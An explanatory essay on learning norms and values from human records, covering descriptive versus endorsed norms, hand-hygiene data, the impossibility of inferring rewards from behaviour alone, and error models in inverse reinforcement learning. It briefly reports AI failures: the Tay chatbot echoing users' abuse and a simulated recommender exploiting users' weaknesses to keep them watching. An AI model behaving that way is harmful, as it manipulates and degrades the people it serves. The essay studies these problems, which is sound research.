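# Separating what people did from what they endorse when learning norms from records

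## What a record shows and what it leaves out

Norm learning tries to infer a community's rules of conduct from evidence instead of writing them down by hand. Builders of AI systems use it because the rules of ordinary life are too numerous and too dependent on circumstance to list in advance. The evidence is usually a record, which is a stored trace of human conduct or judgment, such as a log of actions, a court decision, a rating or a text. Records are plentiful, but they show what people did without showing by themselves whether any person or institution endorsed it, meaning judged that it was right or that people should repeat it. A machine that learns from records without separating conduct from endorsement picks up people's lapses along with their standards.

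### Two meanings of "norm"

The word "norm" is used for both what people do and what they endorse. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated the descriptive norm, what most people do, from the injunctive norm, what most people approve or disapprove of. They thought researchers confused the two because people usually do what they approve of, so in most settings one is a fair guide to the other.

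Their littering experiments show that what people do can change while what they endorse stays the same. In a hospital parking garage, they tucked a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car and watched whether returning drivers dropped it on the ground. When they had scattered litter on the floor beforehand, 41% of drivers littered, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. American society disapproved of littering equally in both conditions, so the difference reflects the state of the floor and is very little evidence of the drivers' standards. In a later experiment in a hospital garage, they left plenty of litter on the floor but, for some drivers, swept it into piles, a sign that somebody minded. An assistant then dropped a handbill in front of the drivers to draw their attention to the floor. Of the drivers who saw scattered litter, 45% littered, compared with 18% of those who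 saw it swept into piles.

Those last two figures come from only 59 people. But according to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues again found that the state of the surroundings changed how much people littered. Cialdini and his co-authors had found that a single conspicuous piece of litter made people litter less. The replication, however, found that even one piece can lead people to litter.

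Either kind of norm can exist without the other. Nearly all Americans eat pizza, but nobody thinks they must. Slavery and child labor were common through much of history, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to practice them, as Tworek and Cimpian (2016) point out in *Why Do People Tend to Infer “Ought” From “Is”?*. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of cheating, which is frequent even though most people think it is impermissible. They built a program that learns norms from English sentences and stores how often people do something separately from whether they may do it. "People never eat on the bus" fills the frequency slot, and "you should not eat on the bus" fills the permission slot. Either slot can be left empty, so the program can record that something is common without recording whether it is allowed.

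Most records have no such second slot, but a learner can often infer approval from how common a behavior is. The cross-cultural study *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compared people's estimates of how common 150 behaviors were, each in a particular situation, with ratings of how appropriate they were, and found a correlation of 0.84. Because guesses based on frequency would often be right, the failures are easy to miss. But that correlation leaves nearly 30% of the variation in approval unexplained, and the study measured how common people thought the behaviors were, not how often they occurred.

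### A hand-washing log

In an invented example, a hospital's electronic log covers 100 patient contacts, and staff washed their hands before 40 of them. In a survey, 95 of 100 staff say that they should wash before every contact. A system that copies the log washes 40% of the time. A system that always picks the most frequent action in the log never washes, because staff skipped washing 60 times. A system that learns the norm the staff endorse washes every time.

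Real figures are fairly close to the invented hospital's. Hilt, Berends and colleagues (2025), in *Compliance and Performance of Hand Hygiene in Dutch General Practice Offices*, installed hand-rub dispensers with electronic counters in four practices. They counted 1,786 uses against an estimated 4,322 occasions that called for one, or 41%. The staff put their own rate at 86%, but that is a belief about what they did, not a statement of approval. The closest evidence on approval comes from a Finnish survey of intensive-care nurses and physicians, *Infection prevention knowledge and perceptions*, in which 768 of 805 respondents (95%) felt that hand hygiene was important in their unit. Calling hand hygiene important is a weaker claim than saying it should happen every time, so the invented hospital's staff are somewhat stricter than the real evidence supports.

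The Dutch dispensers also show that a log can misstate even what people did. They registered only hand rub, so they missed anyone who washed with soap and water. They also could not register whether people cleaned their hands at the right moment. One practice repeated the measurement during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its rate rose from 42% to 56%. A system that copied that practice's log would have learned one habit from the earlier months and another from the later ones, although the researchers' standard did not change.

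### How a machine uses the log

A system's design determines what it learns from such a log. The simplest kind of learner copies a policy straight from the log. A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation. Both "wash before 40% of contacts, at random" and "wash before every contact" are policies.

A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions to represent what an agent wants. For example, it might give ten points for touching a patient with clean hands and take one off for the time spent cleaning them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. The system looks for scores that would explain what people did, then chooses its own actions to score well. This approach is appealing because what people want should carry over to new situations better than what they happen to do.

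On the invented log, though, an IRL system that assumes the staff mostly do what they want would infer that they slightly prefer not to wash. The same 100 entries fit equally well with the staff wanting to wash but often forgetting, and there is a formal proof that behavior alone cannot determine which explanation of this kind is right.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used it to build Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgments, which they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They took a language model that could already answer commonsense questions and trained it on 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers about everyday situations. Delphi learned to call "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. On new examples from the same collection, it matched the crowd workers'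 judgments 92.8% of the time. What a fine-tuned model learns to predict depends heavily on the data chosen. The same model would learn to predict what staff do if it were trained on the hospital's log, and what they say they should do if it were trained on the survey.

### Four things "endorse" can mean

Saying that a system should learn what people endorse leaves open which people, and when. There are at least four candidates:

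- Approval at the time. The people involved, or those around them, thought the conduct right when it happened. The 95 staff in the invented survey approve of washing in this sense.
- Approval on reflection. This is what people would think after hearing objections and comparing the case with their other beliefs. The philosopher John Rawls called the process reflective equilibrium. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, one sometimes changes a theory to fit moral common sense and sometimes gives up a widely held belief because it does not meet the requirements of justice.
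- Approval by a body with authority. A court, a legislature or the World Health Organization lays down what people should do, whether or not the people it addresses agree.
- Approval by later generations, who look back on conduct with values of their own.

People's first answers can conflict with their considered ones. The invented staff say that washing should come before every contact, but many would presumably allow an exception for a patient whose heart has just stopped. A system trained on their first answer would still stop to wash before treating that patient.

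The World Health Organization recommends alcohol rub over soap and water for routine use, but some staff at the Dutch practices disagreed. Of the 36 staff whom Hilt and colleagues questioned, 17 preferred soap and water and 16 preferred the rub.

Later generations have overturned both the popular opinion and the law of earlier ones, most plainly on slavery. They do not always become stricter. Everyday norms have become more permissive over time, according to the title of the cross-cultural study. An old record may therefore hold good evidence of what people approved of at the time but no evidence of what their descendants would approve of. A designer who wants a machine to learn "the endorsed norm" has to decide what "endorsed" means before collecting any data.

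### Three kinds of record

Behavior logs, court decisions and human feedback each mix conduct with endorsement in their own way.

The behavior in a log reflects people's habits and mistakes as well as their standards. A hand-wash may be missing because a nurse forgot or had both arms full, because the dispenser was empty, or because a doctor thinks the rule is silly. Only the doctor disagrees with the norm, but all four cases leave the same gap in the log. Entries that match the norm are ambiguous too, since someone may wash out of habit or because a supervisor is standing nearby.

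Court decisions can mislead a learner about what judges endorse, even though judges state their conclusions and give reasons. Under stare decisis, courts have a duty to follow certain earlier decisions, called precedents, even when they might have decided differently had the question been new. Suppose that one court adopts a rule and nine later courts apply it. A learner that counts each decision as an endorsement finds ten, when there may have been only one, with the other nine courts following precedent, some of them reluctantly. The count can also become outdated, because the text of all ten decisions stays in the archive unchanged even if a court overrules the first.

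Feedback comes closest to endorsement because raters are asked for their judgment. But rating is also something people do, and they can do it badly. A rater with hundreds of answers to get through may reward one that looks thorough without checking it. Another may rate an answer higher because it agrees with their opinions or praises their question. Either might withdraw the rating after a more careful look. Ratings are therefore decent evidence of what raters approved of at the time, but weaker evidence of what they would approve of on reflection.

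### People also slide from "common" to "right"

Experiments on how people reason about norms suggest that human judges only imperfectly separate what people endorsed from what they did in a record, because the judges also treat how often people do something as evidence that they endorse it.

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 online participants. In the five main studies, participants read short scenes about behavior such as cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch or wearing socks with sandals, and rated each on scales of 0 to 100. After some trivia questions, they read the scenes again, now with a statement that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene behaved that way, and rated them a second time. The table shows how far apart the two versions moved the ratings.

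| Question | Gap between the 80% and 20% versions, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Would most people approve, or think you should do it? | 24 to 30 |
| How moral do other people think it is? | 15 to 21 |
| How likely would you be to do it? | 4 to 9 |
| How moral do you personally think it is? | 1 to 6 |

A statistic about conduct thus shifted people's beliefs about what others approve of by about a quarter of the scale, but barely changed their own moral views. When the researchers pooled the five studies, learning that a behavior was common had no detectable effect on personal moral judgments, and learning that it was rare lowered them slightly. This qualifies the conclusion of *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018), which reported from nine experiments that how common a behavior is consistently influences its moral status. For the familiar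 behaviors that Deutchman and colleagues used, the statistic mostly influenced beliefs about other people. Participants already had opinions about those behaviors, so unfamiliar ones might give a different result.

Tworek and Cimpian propose an explanation for why people make the inference. People tend to explain a custom by the nature of the things involved and neglect its history. Asked why we give roses on Valentine's Day, they think of how beautiful roses are, when the better explanation is that sellers needed a flower they could import in bulk in February. Explaining the custom by the nature of roses makes it seem inevitable, which makes it easy to think it is also proper.

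In their first study, 122 adults read neutral passages about ordinary American habits, such as eating pizza, and said whether things should be that way. Those who favored explanations of the "roses are beautiful" type were more likely to say yes, with a correlation of 0.30. Among 80 children aged four to seven, the correlation was 0.45. These correlations are moderate, so much of the tendency must have other sources. One obvious source is that the inference is often correct, since approval and frequency are closely related.

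People also lose track of which kind of norm they have learned. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that participants inferred approval from frequency and frequency from approval, and tended to confuse the two in recall tasks. If an annotator labeling a record must say whether a community approves of something, but mainly knows how often its members do it, the annotator will probably answer partly from frequency. A label meant to record approval will then partly reflect conduct.

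## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what people value

More entries in the invented hospital log would not settle whether the staff prefer not to wash or want to but often forget. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of what a person does is compatible with every possible account of what they want.

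One model divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is the process that turns the reward function into a policy, π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's forgetfulness, haste and bias, as well as their good sense. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function from it. Any pair (p, R) that yields the observed policy is "compatible" with it.

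Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows the person's full policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. Any remaining difficulty therefore cannot come from a lack of data.

Suppose a nurse washes their hands before each patient contact when the ward is quiet but skips washing when it is busy. An observer who knows this pattern for certain still cannot tell from it alone what the nurse wants.

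### Any reward function fits any behavior

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

We could attribute to the nurse a love of clean hands, a hatred of them, or a wish to infect the patients. Any of these, combined with a planner that always outputs "wash when quiet, skip when busy", predicts the nurse's behavior perfectly. Such a planner is psychologically absurd, but the nurse's behavior doesn't contradict it, so we need other grounds to reject it.

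Researchers already knew that IRL cannot identify a single reward function, but the ambiguities they knew of were milder. Doubling every score leaves behavior unchanged, which is harmless because the ranking of the options stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains no matter how many environments the observer sees. Watching the nurse in both an emergency room and an outpatient clinic adds new actions to explain, but for any reward function, some planner still fits them all.

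This matters for a machine that has to act on what it has inferred. The regret of a policy is the gap between the score it earns and the score that the best possible policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that the machine might follow,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

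Whatever the machine does, some reward function that it cannot rule out makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one. Suppose a robot must either wash or skip, and one action is worth 1 and the other −1, but the robot does not know which is which. Choosing the wrong action gives the worst possible regret, 2. If the robot flips a coin, its expected score is 0 and its regret is 1. If it favors either action, its regret exceeds 1 whenever that action is the bad one. A machine that knows nothing except behavior therefore has no safe way to hedge, although the bound describes a worst case and does not predict how a typical system will perform.

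Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs, which reproduce the behaviour without explaining it. The table compares them with the interpretation most people would give. The last column shows what a machine would do if it adopted each reward function and pursued it competently.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the nurse | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
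| Greedy: takes the highest-scoring action | 1 for exactly what the nurse does, 0 for anything else | Wants to wash when quiet and skip when busy, and never errs | Washes when quiet, skips when busy |
| Indifferent: outputs the nurse's policy whatever the scores | 0 for everything | Wants nothing | Anything at all |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest-scoring action | −1 for exactly what the nurse does, 0 for anything else | Wants the opposite of every act, and always fails | Skips when quiet, washes when busy |
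| Sensible: takes the highest-scoring action when quiet, skips under pressure | 1 for washing, 0 for skipping | Values washing and lapses under pressure | Always washes |

All four rows predict the nurse's behavior exactly, but each leads to a different machine. On the podcast AXRP (2020), host Daniel Filan asked whether a perfectly rational person is indistinguishable from one who does exactly the worst thing according to the opposite reward function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said yes. He added that a system trained only to match human behavior, with no further assumptions, learns a planner and reward function that are basically nonsense.

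### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every compatible pair gives the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
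2. One can build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few extra lines of code, such as "score 1 if the action matches this policy". The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly longer than the policy.
3. The sensible pair has to contain more, because it must also specify where the person errs and by how much.

Steps 1 and 2 put the degenerate pairs close to the minimum. Step 3 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. Seeing an irrelevant number, such as digits from their social security number, influences how much people will pay for goods. This anchoring bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also depend on who wrote it, since American and Indian observers explain the same behavior in systematically different ways.

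The nurse faces only two situations, so the sensible pair is hardly longer than the others. Step 3 is therefore persuasive only for real people, whose behaviour is more complex, and even then it is open to doubt. The shortest description of how the planets move uses the law of gravity and the planets' starting positions. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might likewise use that person's actual wants and mistakes. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, and we could not use simplicity to choose between them.

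Occam's razor also fails when two explanations are about equally simple, and one such tie does not depend on the conjecture. If every score in the sensible pair is reversed, and the planner is reversed so that it treats high scores as low and low scores as high, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between a reward function and its exact opposite. In the reversed version, the nurse wants never to wash, washes against that wish when the ward is quiet, and skips washing under pressure. A machine that served this nurse's supposed wishes would never wash.

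These results depend on the programming language, because the length of a program does. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Choosing the shortest program would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the highest score have short programs. They concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Designing a language to favor the sensible pair is of little practical use, though, because the designer would already have to know which pair was sensible.

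Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs in the table but allows mixtures of them, such as a nurse who is greedy when the ward is quiet and indifferent when it is busy.

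### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is, unless one adds a further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of this is-ought gap. Behavior is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and an assumption about the planner is the further premise. They also put the point in terms of probability. To work out how likely a policy is, given a reward function, one has to add up over all possible planners:

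P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

P(p) is the probability of each planner before any observation. Without it, the observer cannot compute the sum or begin to learn about R.

The parallel between Theorem 1 and Hume's gap is close but not exact. The theorem concerns the step from what people do to what they want, and what the nurse wants is arguably still a fact about the nurse. Hume's gap also lies between what people want, or approve of, and what is right. Even if a learner could establish that the nurse values washing, it would still need a reason to think the nurse's values are the ones to follow.

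*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) extends the is-ought argument to every method that trains AI on human data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses records of which of two answers people preferred, and inverse reinforcement learning uses records of what people did. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. These principles are normative, but Spizzirri argues that the model learns only which revisions count as compliant, which is again a matter of fact.

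In Spizzirri's account, a rater who prefers one answer might be expressing a deep ethical commitment, a whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding, or a plan to influence the future model. The recorded choice is the same in every case, but Spizzirri goes too far in holding that no amount of further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity. These are mostly psychological differences, which can be tested given ordinary assumptions about people. A rater acting on a whim may well choose differently next week, and one who misunderstood the options will probably change their answer after an explanation. Spizzirri is more convincing about what such tests leave unresolved. Even if every choice expressed a deep commitment, the data would show only that raters have those commitments.

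Spizzirri considers the objection that a designer need not derive values from data alone, but can assume a framework and use the data to fill in the details. In assistance games, for example, the designer assumes that a person has a utility function, which is a single numerical ranking of outcomes, and the machine estimates it through interaction. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap between data and values to the choice of framework, because assuming that a utility function can capture what people value is already a normative position. Spizzirri also argues that this position is false, because the philosopher Isaiah Berlin showed that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

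*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that AI researchers often take rational choice theory for granted when they learn preferences from behavior. It disputes three assumptions that come with the theory: that people approximately maximize expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values.

But Spizzirri's reply shows only that a framework needs a defense, which the objection never denied. Berlin's view is influential but not established. A designer who accepts it can use a looser framework that leaves some options unranked. Spizzirri answers that the machine must eventually choose one action, and so must weigh the values anyway. People must do the same, and that doesn't make their choices worthless. Armstrong and Mindermann start from the same gap but reach a milder conclusion. They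 hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will let a learner infer the rest.

### Copying values or anchoring them

The simplest assumption a designer could add is that machines ought to have our values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, accept that this makes the inference valid, since "people value this" and "machines ought to have our values" together imply that machines ought to value it. They still think it is a bad premise. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would cheat too. People also do not want all the values they observe in one another, because they know they will observe bad behaviour along with good.

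Kim and colleagues call alignment "mimetic" when a machine copies human behavior, preferences, survey answers or expressed values, and "anchored" when designers tie its conduct to principles whose authority does not come from observing people. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as misleading a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

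Kim and colleagues' main example of mimetic failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. They contrast Tay with a robotic wheelchair that Johnson and Kuipers built, which learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. The method worked because those pedestrians were considerate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same wheelchair would have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. They count the wheelchair as a hybrid because its designers supplied a standard of their own by choosing whom it would watch.

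Tay and the jostling wheelchair are examples of copying conduct, and a machine that copied only what people endorse would avoid many such failures, but not all. Kim and colleagues point out that "many people find deception to be unethical" is itself a description of people. They also cite the Pennsylvania legislators who voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote. That decision was an endorsement by a body with authority, and a machine that learned from the record of it would have learned an injustice.

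They favor hybrid approaches that take the standard from a principle and the facts from observation. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for an action must still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. Someone who steals a watch because they want it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would add security and nobody would get away with it. A driver who pushes into moving traffic without waiting for a gap may pass the test in places where other drivers expect this and make room. The machine has to observe local drivers to learn whether they do, but it does not get the principle from them.

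This keeps popular opinion from becoming the standard by default. But somebody still has to choose the principles, and Kim and colleagues' claim to derive theirs from logic alone will not persuade everyone. Critics can at least see an anchor and argue with it, whereas in a purely mimetic system, the decision to treat people's behaviour as the standard is easy to mistake for a technical detail.

### What normative assumptions look like

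The premises needed to infer values from behaviour need not be grand moral principles. Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. Because both pairs predict the same behaviour, observing behaviour cannot confirm or refute the assumption. Armstrong sees it as part of the definition of what a person wants, so one can only ask whether the definition is a good one.

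*Normative assumptions: regret*, a post by Armstrong, describes a person who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Their behavior alone doesn't rule out that they prefer the iPhone and simply like saying otherwise. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, they must prefer the sword.

The person might still, oddly, want the sword, want to lie about it, and be very bad at lying. To deal with this, Armstrong lets the person do things that raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. If they repeatedly try to get it and are then pleased to have it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational and want it. Simplicity alone could not show what the person wants, but it helps once the assumption about regret is in place.

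Under the same assumption, a remark by the nurse after a busy shift, such as "I should have washed", is evidence against the greedy pair, in which the nurse wanted to skip washing all along. But the assumption's reliability depends on the circumstances of the remark. Armstrong notes that a person may misstate their feelings about a gift when a beloved relative has just given it to them, and a nurse may express regret because a supervisor is listening. A rule specifying exactly when to trust regret would be complicated, and its complexity would bring back the original difficulty of telling errors from values.

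Other normative assumptions concern which features of a situation should matter. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the original, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more because the seller has complimented them instead of insulting them. In the third, the exchange is broadcast to the world. The change in behavior might be the same each time, but Armstrong would call the original a bias and the public version perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between. We make these judgments because we think public humiliation, unlike a random number, is relevant to what people value.

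The nurse's case depends on a similar judgment about a busy ward. Skipping washing is a lapse if being busy should make no difference, but the nurse may endorse skipping it when the ward is busy because a patient's heart has stopped.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can sometimes help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call looks the same either way. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell which it was, provided they knew what its parts meant, but working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

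Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to labeled examples in machine learning. Some are so familiar that nobody thinks to state them, such as the assumption that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry and that this is not good. Others specify how to settle conflicts within one person, such as the assumption that moral values outrank matters of taste. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete handwritten list would be prohibitively complex, and they suspect that programmers add such assumptions without noticing whenever they "correct obvious errors" in a dataset.

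Gorman and Armstrong built a simulation to show what happens when a system treats what people do as what they value. A recommender picks one of 1,000 videos a day for each of 150 simulated users. Some features of a video match what a user enjoys, while others, such as cliffhangers, exploit the user's weaknesses. A recommender that knew everything about the users and picked the videos they were most likely to finish got them to finish about 77% of them. One that picked the videos they would enjoy most got them to finish about 46%. But on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, the first left users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. The size of this gap depends on the model's setup, in which exploiting a weakness never benefits the user. Gorman and Armstrong could measure the gap only because they had written the users' preferences themselves, which a log of viewing times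 does not contain.

### Discarding choices made in suspect conditions

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They have traditionally relied on revealed preference, the principle that if someone chooses x over y, then x is better for them. This fails when the same person chooses x in one setting and y in another. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule for such cases, which works in three steps:

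1. Describe each choice as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition", which is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the time of the decision, the way somebody presents the options, and which option is the default.
2. Discard the choices that people made in suspect conditions.
3. Rank x above y only if, among the choices that are left, the person never chooses y when x is available.

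The result is often a partial ranking. Bernheim, who later revised the framework, gives the example of a person who will accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is framed. If none of the framings is suspect, the rule implies only that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. Bernheim and Rangel proved that the ranking never contains cycles, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. They also proved that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice that the analyst has kept.

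In the nurse's case, the options are "wash" and "skip", and the state of the ward is the ancillary condition. If the analyst keeps both conditions, the rule ranks neither option above the other, because the nurse sometimes chooses each. If the analyst discards the busy ward as suspect, washing ranks above skipping, and discarding the quiet ward instead reverses that order. The log is identical in all three cases, so the ranking depends on which condition, if any, the analyst discards.

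Bernheim and Rangel offer a criterion for that decision. A condition is suspect if the person misunderstands their options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This behaviour doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car. Evidence that a condition is suspect can come from brain research, a simple test of what the person knew, or the person's statement that they had overlooked something.

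By this criterion, a busy ward is a suspect condition if it makes the nurse forget to wash, but not if the nurse remembers and decides to save the time. The log does not record which happened. Someone must also first decide whether the state of the ward is an ancillary condition at all. One could argue that it changes the options themselves, because washing delays care for other patients when they are waiting. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts will draw this line in different places.

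In their scheme, the analyst decides, at least provisionally, which conditions are suspect, relying on what reasonable people would agree about. Anyone who objects can put the discarded choices back and see whether the conclusion changes. Further evidence about how people processed the information can also narrow the dispute, but neither step removes the need for someone to make the judgment.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking people which of their own choices should count only produces one more choice, made under conditions of its own. A person who plans on Monday to skip dessert on Tuesday, and then orders it, might say on Sunday that the Monday choice should count. But the person is as detached from the temptation on Sunday as on Monday, so the Sunday answer cannot show whether detachment leads to better decisions. Asking whether the Sunday choice should count would require a further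 choice, and so on without end.

They also do not accept that the more frequent choice should be taken as what people value. The answer would depend on what one counts, and people may understand their options best in a rare condition, as could be the case on a quiet ward. In the invented log, going by frequency would make the lapses the standard.

Bernheim later pointed out that many accounts of error are circular. Economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. He avoids this by defining a mistake as a choice based on a misunderstanding, and he doubts that people have a complete set of "true preferences" to discover. He openly starts from the premise that correctly informed people are the best judges of their own well-being, which is also a normative assumption.

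The premise also limits the rule's use for learning norms. The rule ranks options by how good they are for the person choosing, but hand-washing largely protects patients. If a nurse who fully understood the options skipped washing in every condition, the rule would rank skipping above washing. We could learn something about the nurse's convenience from that ranking, but not whether the nurse, the patients or the hospital thought skipping was right.

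## Models of human error in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually keep every choice, including those that Bernheim and Rangel's rule would discard because people made them in suspect conditions. They build a formula for people's errors into the planner, then search for the reward function that would have produced the record if people erred that way. The formula is a normative assumption because it determines which recorded choices count as mistakes. Changing it can reverse what a learner concludes from the same data.

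### Boltzmann rationality

The most common formula assumes that people choose better options more often, with random errors. This assumption, Boltzmann rationality, takes its name from a formula in physics:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value(a)).

P(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and value(a) is how good the action is for them, including its later consequences. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing by the total over all the options gives probabilities that add up to 1. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

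With only two options, the formula reduces to

β × (value of washing − value of skipping) = ln(P(wash) / P(skip)).

Staff in the invented hospital washed before 40 of 100 patient contacts, so the right-hand side is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The negative sign means the staff prefer not to wash.

The log determines only the product of β and the gap in value, so a gap of −0.41 with β at 1 fits as well as a gap of −4.1 with β at 0.1. Both gaps are negative. Under this formula, people value most whatever they do most often. The formula allows for errors, but not for an error that people make more often than they choose correctly.

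Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey a branch of economics that uses the same formula but explains the apparent randomness differently. Its models assume that each person always takes the best option, and that their choices look random only because an observer cannot see everything they see. If so, none of the 60 skipped washes was a mistake, and each had a reason that the log left out. Both explanations predict the same log and differ only in whether they count any of the skips as mistakes.

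Rawat and Rust also point out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people take it fits any record perfectly. On the hospital log, this gives ln 0.4 − ln 0.6 = −0.41, the same answer as before. The "preference" inferred from the log with the Boltzmann model is just the washing rate on a different scale.

### Adding forgetfulness

Suppose instead that the staff forget about washing at 55% of contacts, and always skip it when they forget. At the other 45% they remember, and choose according to the Boltzmann formula. All 40 washes must then come from the 45 contacts at which they remembered, so they washed at 40/45 = 89% of those. The odds of washing are 40 to 5, so β times the gap is ln 8 = 2.08. Under this assumption, the same log implies that the staff strongly prefer to wash.

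For any forgetting rate f, β times the gap is ln(0.4 / (0.6 − f)). The table gives some values.

| Contacts at which staff forget | Washing rate when they remember | β × gap | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | Skip |
| 10% | 44% | −0.22 | Skip |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 40% | 67% | 0.69 | Wash |
| 55% | 89% | 2.08 | Wash |
| 59% | 98% | 3.69 | Wash |

Every row predicts exactly 40 washes in 100 contacts. The log rules out forgetting rates above 60%, because staff cannot have forgotten at the contacts where they washed. It cannot narrow the range further, so the 55% has to come from a source other than the log.

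Even with the right forgetting rate, the strength of the preference is uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure. At a rate of 55%, only five of the 100 contacts are deliberate skips. If the staff had happened to wash four more times, the odds would be 44 to 1 and the result 3.78. With four fewer washes, the odds would be 36 to 9 and the result 1.39.

A reminder trial could estimate the forgetting rate. On randomly chosen shifts, staff could wear a badge that buzzes as they approach a patient. If the buzz ends forgetting and changes nothing else, the washing rate on those shifts shows how often staff wash when they remember. A rise from 40% to 89% would imply a forgetting rate of 1 − 0.40/0.89 = 55%. A rise to 60% would imply a forgetting rate of 33% and only a mild preference for washing. If the rate stayed at 40%, forgetting would be a poor explanation, and staff would probably be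 skipping on purpose.

The condition that the buzz "changes nothing else" is hard to meet. A badge may make staff feel watched, and a nurse who washes to stay out of trouble has not shown that they value washing. Telling staff truthfully that the badge records nothing would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

Economists also use changed environments as outside evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two environments can identify the reward function up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The proof assumes a particular planner, close to the Boltzmann planner.

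### False beliefs and temptation

Some human errors, such as forgetting, are random, but many follow a pattern. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for two patterned errors, false beliefs and inconsistency over time.

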